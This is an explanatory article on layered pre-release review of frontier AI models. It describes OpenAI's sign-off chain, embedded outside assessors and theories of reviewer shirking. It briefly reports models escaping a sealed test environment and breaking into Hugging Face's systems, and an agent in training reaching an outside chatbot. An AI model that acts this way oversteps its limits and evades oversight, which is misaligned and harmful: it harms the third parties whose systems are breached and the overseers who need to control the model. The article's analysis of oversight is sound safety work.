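# Multiple sign-offs in AI red-teaming and pre-deployment review

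## How an AI model is tested and approved for release

Companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems at the time) run several checks on each new model before releasing it to the public. Automated tests measure what the model can do. Testers, sometimes including outside organisations, try to make it misbehave. A group of safety staff reads the results, an executive decides whether to release the model, and a committee of the board may oversee that decision. Each distinct check is a review layer, and each recorded decision that the model may go on to the next step is a sign-off.

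The practice is only a few years old. According to a UK government paper on emerging practice, many leading companies committed in July 2023 to safety processes that included model evaluations and red teaming. A red team is a group of testers who try to make a model behave harmfully to find its flaws. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its first rulebook for catastrophic risks, which set up a Safety Advisory Group to oversee the process, according to the policy database AGORA's entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

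Several layers of review are useful because if one check misses a flaw, another may find it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states the principle as "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." But extra layers add less protection if the people at each layer work less hard than they would if theirs were the only one, and someone who knows that four other groups will look at the same model has a reason to do so. Whether reviewers of AI models actually do this is an empirical question, and answering it requires knowing who checks what and in which order.

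### OpenAI's chain, step by step

OpenAI is a useful example because it has published much of its procedure. The core of it is in the *Preparedness Framework* (second version, April 2025), which covers three abilities: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research, including research that makes the model itself stronger). The framework addresses harms on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each ability, OpenAI sets a High threshold, at which a model significantly worsens an existing route to such harm, and a Critical threshold, at which it could open a new one.

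In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for Californian and European regulators. It covers harms from a much lower level, about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and also includes harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework.

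The newest source is OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). OpenAI wrote it after its models escaped a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The post divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

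A model that has just finished training has probably had some review already, since OpenAI's September 2026 post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and scored feedback). The model's next hurdle, before launch review, is the move out of the sealed research environment and onto employees' machines.

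*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, describes the tests at this point. Testers work with the model itself and replay records of past work in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. They check whether the model bypasses security restrictions, and whether a monitor could tell from its written reasoning that it was about to do so. OpenAI's staff judge the results, and OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review their determinations. After this sign-off, the model can access the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. Monitoring covers all of this use, and staff review the resulting alerts before a public launch.

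The launch review itself begins with automated evaluations, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations and runs on every model within the framework's scope. Evaluators are supposed to test a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), to find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model. A score counts as a sign of High or Critical ability if it reaches a level that OpenAI fixed beforehand. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since attackers may later find better methods. Staff compile the scores, with notes on anything odd, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group.

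OpenAI's top management appoints leaders from different parts of the company to the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The group's members read the Capabilities Report and decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. They can recommend safeguards if it has, recommend no further action if it has not, or ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive.

Most of what people think of as red-teaming happens in the deep dive, which may include expert red-teamers, consultations with specialists, laboratory studies and evaluations by outside organisations. The people involved check whether the automated scores described the model accurately, and they report their findings to the Safety Advisory Group. The group has usually seen the automated results before it decides whether a deep dive is necessary, so if those results are reassuring, the deep dive may never happen. Some launches therefore go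 through fewer stages of review than the written process lists.

OpenAI has since supplemented the red team's work with an internal system that automatically attacks its most advanced models before public launch and rechecks how well they hold up, 日本時事新聞 reports. The results of capability and safety testing then appear in a system card, a public document that accompanies the launch.

The role of outside testers is less certain. In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI commits to bringing in third parties only if it decides that a launch warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". By November 2026, the company described third-party tests as part of preparing its most capable models. According to *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ*, in the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, outsiders had until then been brought in only at the last stage before a release, too late to catch behaviour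 that took shape in training.

A pilot programme partly changes this. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff will work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

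Apollo's arrangement has the most public detail. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its terms, which give six people four months and access to selected models, saved copies from training, training data, test results and monitoring systems. They will test four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to black out confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

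Critics consider this scrutiny too limited. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The narrow scopes also matter because an outsider who examines one question closely can't be relied on to catch other problems, and colleagues inside the company could easily forget that.

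If a model has reached the High threshold, the Safety Advisory Group needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. Staff use it to list the ways the harm could occur, match each one to a safeguard, give evidence of how well the safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk. The group then assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend launch, request more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited launch. It may also consult independent experts. OpenAI expects that most launches may need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing, because earlier launches already put the safeguards in place. This saves a lot of repeated work, but it also means that the people who review a launch rely on those who reviewed the previous one.

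The recommendation and the reasons for it go to OpenAI's chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. This launch approver decides whether to accept the remaining risk and release the model, and may depart from the group's advice. Under the May 2026 framework, OpenAI also documents why it considers the risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision, and its members can observe the process and request reports. They focus more on whether management followed a sound procedure than on whether the model is safe, although the board can also reverse a decision.

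After launch, automated classifiers, AI agents and human investigators monitor how the model is used. They look for people trying to mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and for misbehaviour by the model itself. Reports also come from employees, users, regulators and the press. Response teams sort and investigate these reports, and pass the most serious to the authorities where the law requires it. OpenAI decides at least every six months whether the written risk assessments for its most capable models need an update.

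OpenAI leaves one risk, harmful manipulation, almost entirely to monitoring after launch. It considers many forms of manipulation, such as influence campaigns, easier to deal with this way than by evaluating the model beforehand, and it describes its methods for assessing them as being at an early stage. The company made this choice openly and in writing, which is different from quietly skimping on a check.

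### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other developers' chains share part of this outline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in a 2025 edition, lists nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but notes that some policies differ substantially. OpenAI says its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's. The two companies differ more in what they let outsiders see. РБК-Україна reports that Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access as an employee, whereas thezvi judges that OpenAI's pilot does not meet a similar promise that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September 2026. An Anthropic reviewer may therefore have an outsider available who can see much of the same evidence, while an OpenAI reviewer has several who each see part of it. Google DeepMind's policy also uses thresholds,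 but that does not establish that its internal groups meet in the same order as OpenAI's or have the same reporting lines.

### How one check can depend on another

Most of OpenAI's chain is sequential review, where reviewers work one after another and later ones see earlier results. The Safety Advisory Group reads the automated scores, the deep dive tests whether those scores were right, and leadership reads the group's advice. The alternative is blind parallel review, in which reviewers examine the same model without seeing each other's findings until all have reported. Having four embedded assessors does not by itself give OpenAI blind parallel review, because they have different assignments and only one of them could notice many of the flaws.

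Sequential review lets a later reviewer spend scarce hours on whatever an earlier one found suspicious. But it also makes the reviewers' judgements, and possibly their effort, depend on each other.

The political scientist Scott Sagan calls the effort problem "social shirking", which means checking less carefully because others are also checking. Earlier and later reviewers can both do it. A red-teamer may stop early because they expect the Safety Advisory Group to go over everything, and a member of that group may skim the report because they assume the red team was thorough.

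Diffusion of responsibility is a related idea from psychology, in which a person feels less obliged to act on a problem because others could act on it. Unlike shirking, which affects whether anyone finds the flaw, it affects what people do once they know about it. For example, five employees might see the same worrying alert and each assume that another has reported it, so nobody does.

The time between noticing a problem and acting on it is worth measuring, though a delay proves little by itself. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. The delay could mean that people were waiting for each other to act, or that they were working out what had happened, as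 one would want.

A correlated miss is a flaw that several reviewers overlook for the same reason, such as shared tools or assumptions. For example, if OpenAI's automated tests failed to draw out a dangerous skill, the Capabilities Report would show a low score, the Safety Advisory Group would see no need for a deep dive, and leadership would read that the group had no concerns. Three sets of people would have signed off, all relying on the same measurement. From the outside this can look like shirking, but it can happen even when every reviewer is diligent. The remedy might be a different test, since telling reviewers to try harder would not help.

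### What would show that reviewers check less

Establishing social shirking requires showing that the same reviewer, with the same time and access, checks less when told that another review follows. Missed flaws, however many, are not enough, because social shirking is a claim about why a person put in less effort.

An experiment could test whether red-teamers work differently when they expect a second review. Researchers would randomly assign red-teamers from one pool to two groups and give everyone the same model, hours and tools. They would tell one group that the launch decision will rest on their review alone, and the other that a second team will test the model after them. They would then record how many attacks each person tried, how many transcripts each person read, and when each person stopped. Ideally, they would use a model with known flaws and measure each person's catch rate,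 the share of those flaws that the person finds. Effort counts are weaker evidence because a skilled tester may try fewer attacks and choose them better.

The result to look at is the individual's, not the chain's. Say a reviewer finds eight of ten known flaws when working alone, and six of ten when expecting a successor. The two reviewers together might still find nine. The company is better off with both of them, and social shirking has happened all the same. (It would matter a great deal to a company that had budgeted for the second reviewer on the assumption that the first would go on finding eight.)

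One reason to prefer the version in which the other review comes afterwards is that an earlier review can provide evidence about the model. If an earlier team found nothing, a reviewer may reasonably spend less time on it. A review that hasn't happened yet provides no such evidence, so if effort still drops, the reviewer is responding to the presence of another checker.

Real launches offer no such control, and at least five other explanations can account for a poor review.

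The reviewer may have missed flaws because they had too little time, as anyone with only three days to test will leave things out. If that is the only reason, the reviewer will find the missed flaws when given more days, and expecting another review will make no difference.

Reviewers may lack the authority to stop a launch. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and leadership decides, so a flaw can reach the public even after reviewers have found and documented it. The first step in investigating such a case is to check whether the flaw was in their report. Reviewers who expect management to overrule them may also search less carefully, even if they aren't thinking about other reviewers. This is harder to detect than a documented flaw that leadership chose to release.

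Reviewers may have missed the flaw because there was no test for it. In that case, a lone reviewer with plenty of time would have missed it too, however careful they were. OpenAI's account of harmful manipulation describes an area where the tests are immature.

Pressure to launch may have weakened every check at once. ITPro reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the allegation is true, it would explain hasty reviews at every layer, including any layer with no other to back it up. Pressure and shirking can also reinforce each other, since a reviewer under pressure may use the next team's review as an excuse to do less. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to vary the deadline and the promise of a second review independently.

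In their plain form, these four explanations all predict that a reviewer does equally well with and without a successor, so the controlled comparison is very useful for ruling them out. It is much less useful for ruling out the fifth, a sensible division of labour. If a biologist is going to test the model for help with weapons next week, a cybersecurity tester ought to spend less time on biology today. Hearing about the biologist would therefore reduce that tester's effort on biology, just as it would under social shirking. But under a division of labour, the tester spends the freed time on cybersecurity and finds more there, and the biologist knows that biology is now the biologist's job. Under shirking, the tester doesn't use the time for other testing, or each tester leaves a problem to a colleague who never agreed to take it.

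## What theory predicts when reviewers know that others will check

The claim that extra checkers can make a system less safe comes largely from a debate about guards at nuclear plants. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts told the US Congress that nuclear facilities needed more security staff. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this response, though the simplest and most tempting, could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

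The usual case for a backup is arithmetic. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, which quotes Sagan's article at length, gives an example from Jonathan Bendor's work on redundancy in government. If a car has two separate brake circuits and each fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred. A third circuit lowers that to one in a thousand. This holds only if the circuits fail independently, and Sagan thinks that backups in organisations are often not independent. He describes three ways redundancy can backfire: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

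A common-mode error is a fault that disables all the components together. Its counterpart in AI review is a correlated miss, in which reviewers overlook the same problem. Sagan's example of a common-mode error is an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines too. If engine failures are rare, an aircraft with two engines has about 80% of the crash risk of an aircraft with one, but a third engine raises it to about 120%, because any of the three might catch fire.

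Social shirking is the mechanism that bears most directly on reviewers. Sagan observes that backup people, unlike backup parts in a machine, know that the others exist. He thinks technical writers on safety rarely examine the effect of this knowledge because they took their theory from one designed for machines.

Overcompensation happens when people who feel better protected take bigger risks. Sagan applies the idea to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the seals in a booster rocket. Managers at Thiokol, which made the booster, first wanted to postpone the launch, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that the joint had a backup seal. The cold had affected both seals. The official inquiry instead emphasised pressure to launch, and Diane Vaughan emphasised rules that had made the risk seem acceptable. An AI developer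 would be overcompensating if it released a riskier model because its review chain had grown longer, even if every reviewer worked as hard as before.

Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, takes the shirking argument further. He thinks that adding reviewers can make the whole chain worse, beyond making each reviewer lazier. He discusses NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the reason, and that fewer would have had a better chance of catching the error. The crash doesn't establish this, because a hundred people who worked from the same drawings could all have missed the switches while checking as hard as they could.

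### The replies to Sagan

That stronger claim is much harder to support. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied in the same issue of the journal that Sagan's arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. He noted that Sagan doesn't recommend against adding guards.

Bunn also showed how much Sagan's figures depend on one modelling choice. Sagan illustrates shirking with a guard who is 75% effective alone, and assumes that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 60% effective each, and if their failures are independent, the pair is 84% effective, the highest the force reaches. Four guards are about as good as one, and six are useless because each guard's effectiveness has dropped to zero. Bunn keeps the 15% but multiplies instead of subtracting, so each added guard leaves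 the others with 85% of the effectiveness they had. The force then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. If each added guard reduces the others' effectiveness by only 5%, the force climbs to nearly 100% and stays there well past fifteen guards.

Bunn considers multiplication more plausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't believe that effectiveness vanishes after a handful of guards. But he says there was no public data on the true curve, which might even rise at first. Some guards at US plants said they would probably run from a serious attack because they expected to lose, and with enough colleagues they might stand and fight. A red-teamer who doubts that a lone objection could delay a launch might likewise search harder with allies.

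Bunn suggested finding the real curve with mock attacks, which US plants already staged with something like laser-tag weapons. But he noted that guards know when an exercise is under way, so the exercise is likely to hide social shirking. Tests of AI reviewers would have the same problem.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) instead uses simulation to test Sagan's mechanisms, separately and in combination. In its model, managers who see that security is too low hire guards until it seems adequate. The results support two of Sagan's hypotheses, on common-mode error and social shirking, but to different degrees. Common-mode error made the policy backfire because hiring outran the managers' ability to supervise, and attackers got their own people into the force. Shirking alone wasted guards but did not ultimately make security worse, though it increased the damage from infiltration.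 Overcompensation did not cause a backfire on its own, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators.

The shirking result rests on assumed numbers, which appear in Ghaffarzadegan's conference version of the article. A guard works at full effort in a force of normal size, at 70% in a force 20% larger, and at 55% in one at least twice as large. If ten guards are normal, twelve do the work of 8.4. The force therefore gets weaker when it first expands, and it recovers only because the managers keep hiring. On these figures, it takes about 17 guards to do the work that ten did at full effort. A company that adds one reviewer and stops there could end up with weaker review than it had before.

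Ghaffarzadegan summarises several of the other critics who questioned the comparison with spare parts. Yellman thought that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, thought that redundancy's most important effect was to make people feel safe. Apostolakis doubted that extra guards are redundant, since one guard can't necessarily do another's job.

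Apostolakis's objection matters a lot for AI review, where a biologist can't stand in for a cybersecurity tester. The economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on everyone's total effort from those where it depends on the lowest or highest individual effort. Free-riding is tempting when efforts add up, because someone else's work can replace one's own. A biologist who alone covers biology knows that nobody else will do the work they skip. The four outside organisations embedded at OpenAI have mostly separate assignments, so they have little reason to rely on each other.

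### A worked model of free-riding

A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much reviewers might reduce their effort when they do check for the same thing, and when this would cancel the benefit of having more reviewers. It is not an estimate for any company.

Suppose that N reviewers examine an AI model for the same serious flaw. Each decides how carefully to work, and so chooses their own probability of missing the flaw, *m*. If even one reviewer finds it, the company fixes it. If all of them miss it, every reviewer bears a loss B. The marginal effort needed to lower *m* is k/m^a, where a larger *a* means that effort rises more steeply as *m* falls. Once a reviewer has halved their miss rate, the next small improvement takes twice as much effort as it did before if *a* = 1, and four times as much if *a* = 2.

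A reviewer's care makes a difference only if all the others miss the flaw. The benefit of lowering *m* slightly is therefore B times the probability that the others all miss, which is m^(N−1) if everyone works equally hard. Each reviewer stops improving when the benefit equals the cost:

B × m^(N−1) = k/m^a

Solving this for *m* gives the miss rate of each reviewer:

m = (k/B)^(1/(N−1+a))

If the reviewers miss flaws independently, the probability that all of them miss is this number multiplied by itself N times:

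m^N = (k/B)^(N/(N−1+a))

With k/B = 0.01 and *a* = 2, the results are as follows.

| Reviewers | Each one misses | All miss | All miss if nobody relaxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 22% | 4.6% | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 46% | 2.2% | 0.001% |

The last column uses the same arithmetic as the brake circuits. Reviewers who relax do much worse than that, but the company still gains from adding a second one. The system's miss rate falls by more than half, even though each reviewer is now about twice as likely to miss the flaw. The gains from adding more reviewers run out quickly, and the system's miss rate never drops below k/B, which is 1% here, however many the company adds. Two reviewers who didn't relax would already reach that rate.

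At *a* = 1, the system misses the flaw 1% of the time whether it has one reviewer, two or twenty. This is because each halving of the miss rate takes the same amount of work, whoever does it, so a group just divides up the halvings that one person would have done alone.

At *a* = 0.5, each halving of a reviewer's miss rate takes less effort than the one before. If reviewers put in equal effort, the system's miss rate rises as the group grows, from 0.01% with one reviewer to 0.2% with two and 0.4% with three. This is the situation Norman had in mind, where fewer people would catch more. But equal effort is unstable here. If one of two reviewers eases off enough to raise their miss rate by 10%, the other's best response is to cut theirs by 17%, which gives the first a reason to ease off much more. If they keep adjusting to each other over a series of releases, one ends up doing nothing and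 the other does all the work. The system's miss rate then returns to 0.01%, the same as with one reviewer.

*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) proves a more general version. In its model, team members guard a system separately, and all of them suffer the same punishment if nobody finds an error. Each member becomes more likely to miss the error as the team grows. Adding people helps the system only if the marginal cost of care rises by more than 1% when a member's miss probability falls by 1%. This elasticity equals *a* in the illustration above.

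Cheng concludes that a system with more redundancy can be less reliable, but there are two reasons to doubt this would happen often. Cheng considers only outcomes in which everyone works equally hard, and these are unstable whenever the elasticity is below 1, for the reason just given. Cheng also assumes that the cost of never missing anything is infinite. That rules out a cost curve whose elasticity stays below 1 all the way down, so redundancy could reduce reliability only over part of the curve. Free-riding alone therefore seems much more likely to waste reviewers than to make a chain less reliable, which is roughly what Ghaffarzadegan found in a simulation.

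### When one reviewer can see how hard another worked

So far, the reviewers have chosen their effort without knowing what the others chose. In sequential review, which OpenAI mostly uses, later reviewers can see at least some of what earlier ones did. Take two reviewers with *a* = 2 again, but let the later one see how carefully the earlier one worked before starting. (This means seeing the effort, such as how many attacks the earlier reviewer tried, and not the findings.)

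If the earlier reviewer has a miss rate of m₁, the later one's best choice is a miss rate of 0.1/√m₁, so a sloppier predecessor makes the later reviewer more careful. Multiplying the two rates gives a system miss rate of 0.1 × √m₁. The earlier reviewer can foresee that doubling their own miss rate will raise the system's by only about 41%, because the later reviewer will make up part of the difference, and so has less reason to be careful.

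The earlier reviewer minimizes the total of expected loss and effort by setting m₁^(3/2) = 0.2, which means missing the flaw 34% of the time. The later reviewer responds by missing it 17% of the time. Both miss it 5.8% of the time, up from 4.6% when neither can see the other's effort. The arrangement is also unfair to the later reviewer, whose total of effort and expected loss rises from 0.083B to 0.107B, while the earlier reviewer's falls from 0.083B to 0.078B.

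This suggests watching for slack more in the early layers than in the late ones. It also suggests that a later reviewer is a useful backstop only if they notice that the earlier work was thin. If the earlier reviewer relaxes to a 34% miss rate, and the later one wrongly assumes the usual care and so settles for a 22% miss rate, the system misses 7.4% of the time.

People in laboratory experiments exploit their position less than the theory predicts. In *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) had pairs of people contribute to a shared good, either at the same time or one after the other. In one version of the game, total contributions were lower when people moved in turn, as the theory predicts. But the two people's contributions were less unequal than predicted, and first movers didn't gain the expected advantage.

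The prediction also depends on each person knowing how much the other cares. *On sequential and simultaneous contributions under incomplete information* (2011) considers contributors who are unsure how much the others value the shared good. An early contributor then has reason to be cautious about leaving the work to later ones, and total contributions can be higher when people contribute in turn than when they contribute at the same time. A red-teamer who doesn't know how seriously the next team will take the job is in a similar position.

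### Hiding a reviewer's place in the sequence

If reviewers work less carefully when they can see earlier work, a company could hide that work from them. Gershkov and Szentes (2009), in *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition*, study a group whose members all want the same thing but don't know which decision will achieve it. Each member can make an effort to get an imperfect clue. The optimal procedure asks members one at a time, in random order, and tells them neither their position nor what anyone else has reported.

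In the seminar slides *Mechanism Design with Costly Information Acquisition*, Contreary (2011) explains why this works. A person makes the effort to get information only if it is likely enough to change the decision. Someone who knows that several colleagues have already agreed probably won't bother, but someone who might be the first to review or the one breaking a tie has a reason to.

Asking people in turn also saves work. In Contreary's example, each of nine people has a clue that is right two times in three. An organiser who must ask everyone at once would ask five of them. If three of the five agree, the other two did unnecessary work, because they couldn't have changed the majority. An organiser who asks one person at a time can stop when another clue isn't worth the work of getting it.

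The organiser stops collecting reports and decides once the evidence is strong enough, but demands less certainty as the number of reports grows. After many mixed reports, the organiser therefore acts on a slim margin, so one person's report is quite likely to change the decision. Since nobody knows whether they are in that situation, everybody has a reason to do the work.

Shen (2025), in *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information*, finds that secrecy also works when advisers compete. A client consults experts in turn and hires one of them to carry out the advice they gave. The client loses nothing by keeping the earlier consultations secret from each expert. Shen also identifies a problem that may matter for launch approvers. If experts think the client is overconfident in her existing opinion, they have a reason to recommend whatever she believes. Consulting enough experts solves this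 problem, so in this model having more advisers makes each one more honest. The experts want to win the job, which doesn't describe a salaried safety team but may come closer to describing outside testers who hope for another contract.

Much of this applies only partly to red-teaming. In Gershkov and Szentes's model, group members weigh clues that can point either way, and the majority decides. In red-teaming, one demonstrated flaw can outweigh any number of colleagues who found nothing. Contreary also notes that the theory assumes clues can be collected instantly. In practice, when collecting them takes time, people can often guess their place in the order, as when a red team receives a model a week before launch and knows it isn't the first to review it.

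Hiding how hard earlier teams worked is easier than hiding the order. In the worked model, this lowers the system's miss rate from 5.8% back to 4.6%, even if both reviewers know who went first, because the earlier one can no longer push work onto the later one by visibly doing less. But some real reviewers might work harder if they could see that their predecessors had. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) reports an experiment in which only a small minority of subjects were classified as free-riders, and many more would cooperate depending on what others did.

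### When relaxing makes sense

Checking less because others will check is sometimes the right choice. Suppose the loss B falls once, on the company, and each reviewer cares about it as much as the company does. With *a* = 2 and two reviewers, the company would then choose the 22% miss rate for each of them. If it instead insisted that both work as hard as a lone reviewer would, the system's miss rate would be 1%, compared with 10% for one reviewer. This would reduce the expected loss by 0.09B, but the second reviewer's work would cost 0.09B, so the company would be no better off than with one reviewer.

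Reviewers relax too much when the harm falls mainly on people outside the company. If the total harm is ten times the loss that each reviewer bears, the best miss rate for two reviewers drops from 22% to 10% each, and together they should miss the flaw 1% of the time instead of 4.6%. No employee could bear a loss on the scale of the harms that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers, so the total harm is probably much more than ten times a reviewer's loss. Many reviewers also care about such harm for its own sake, which in the model amounts to a larger B.

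Reviewers at an AI developer are also unlikely to have equal stakes, as the model assumes. An executive who approves a disastrous launch could lose their career, while an outside tester who had a few days with the model might lose very little. The reverse could also be true if the tester's reputation depends on catching such problems. In the worked model with *a* = 2, a reviewer who bears only a tenth of the other's loss does nothing. The other then works as if alone, and the system misses the flaw 10% of the time, even though the company has two sign-offs on record.

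The model also multiplies the reviewers' miss rates, which is valid only if the reviewers miss flaws independently. Several of OpenAI's layers rely on the same automated scores. If every reviewer depends on a test that can't detect 5% of flaws, the system will miss at least that 5%, however hard the reviewers work.

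## Experiments on people who check the same work

Psychologists call shirking in groups "social loafing", and they usually study it by giving people the same task alone and in a group. In the classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others joined in. Only a few experiments have used checking tasks, and many of those come from one research group at the Technische Universität Berlin. These experiments suggest that people put in less effort in some arrangements, though not always the ones the free-riding model predicts.

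### Two people watching the same machine

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated control room at a chemical plant. Everyone had to simultaneously order chemicals, exchange coolant, and watch an automated system that diagnosed the state of the plant's reaction chambers. They could check a diagnosis by opening two pieces of raw data, but had to start within five seconds. The researchers told one group that a crewmate was watching the same system and that only the pair's joint result would count.

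People who worked alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a crewmate checked 85. The gap widened over the 48 minutes, as the lone workers checked slightly more and the others slightly less. The two groups reported similar motivation.

Each pair together covered 125 diagnoses and left 19 unchecked, while one person alone covered 112 and left 32. The difference wasn't significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that the second person had not made the system more reliable. That conclusion is too strong, because such a small experiment can easily miss a real gain. Two people who each checked as often as a lone worker, and independently of each other, would have covered about 137. On these figures, the pairs lost about half the benefit of having a second person by relaxing.

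In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) ran two experiments in which people monitored automation that failed, which made it possible to test whether they missed faults. People who shared the monitoring made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone, and the pairs' combined performance was no better than one person's. A third group also worked in pairs but expected individual feedback afterwards. Its members monitored about as well as people working alone, and its pairs did better than one person. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel had already found in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013) that expecting such feedback reduced the effect of sharing the work.

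A 25% drop cancels the benefit of a second person only if a lone checker is already very good. Suppose that one person alone finds a share *p* of the failures, and that each member of a pair finds 0.75*p*. If they miss failures independently, the pair finds

1 − (1 − 0.75*p*)²

which is less than *p* only when *p* is above about 89%. If a lone checker finds 90%, the pair finds slightly less. If a lone checker finds 40%, the pair finds 51%. Red teams probably find well under 89% of a model's flaws, so a second team that caused the same amount of relaxing would still be useful, unless both teams tended to miss the same things.

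### Going first and going second

In these monitoring experiments, the two people worked at the same time. Reviewers in OpenAI's chain mostly work one after another, and other experiments have used the same arrangement.

So far, first checkers who knew that a second would follow have not done measurably less than people working alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes a study by Bertović in which people looked for cracks and other faults in ultrasonic images of a copper component. Those who expected a second inspection found as many faults as those who worked alone. Cymek and Manzey (2022) also found no drop among first inspectors in a simulated chemical plant, whether or not the second inspector would see their results.

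Cymek's 2024 experiments used images that resembled mammograms. Participants searched 320 of them for the letter E, which was rare, and had to ignore the letter F. They sharpened each image piece by piece with the mouse so the software could record where they looked and for how long. In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspectors saw nothing of the first inspectors' work. Neither group searched less or found fewer targets than people working alone. Lone inspectors found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected if two lone inspectors missed targets independently.

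In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks they believed a partner had made. The marks came from a script, which marked every target correctly for three quarters of the images and then marked none of the last nine.

| | Alone | First of two | Second of two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds spent per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Targets found out of the last nine | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
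| False alarms in the whole experiment | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

The first inspectors took longer than people working alone, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Cymek suggests that they may have worked harder because someone else could judge their marks. The free-riding model, in which an early reviewer relaxes because a later one will compensate, leaves out the embarrassment of having a colleague find what you missed. A red-teamer whose report goes to the next team might also want to avoid that embarrassment.

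These null results don't rule out a modest drop. Cymek had about 20 people in each group, enough to detect only large differences. If expecting a second review made red-teamers 10% less careful, an experiment of this size would probably not show it.

Second checkers sometimes put in less effort when the first checker is highly reliable. In the chemical plant study, Cymek and Manzey found that people who received the results of a highly reliable first inspector checked much less and found fewer defects. Under a sensible division of labour, they would have put the effort they saved into the parallel task that was theirs alone, but they didn't. Conte and Jacobs (1997) found that people who proofread a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors. This didn't happen when the colleague was less reliable.

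Reputation seems to matter less than what people see of their partner's work. In another study by Bertović, second inspectors who heard that the first was highly experienced found as many faults as those who had not heard this. The first inspector had caught only 66% of the faults, so both groups could see that some remained.

In Cymek's 2024 experiment, however, second inspectors did not spend significantly less time searching or make significantly fewer detections than people working alone, even when their partner had been reliable for most of the session. Cymek suspects this was because they had no other tasks competing for their attention. If so, members of a safety review group would be more likely to skim a good red-team report in a week when they also have three other models to review.

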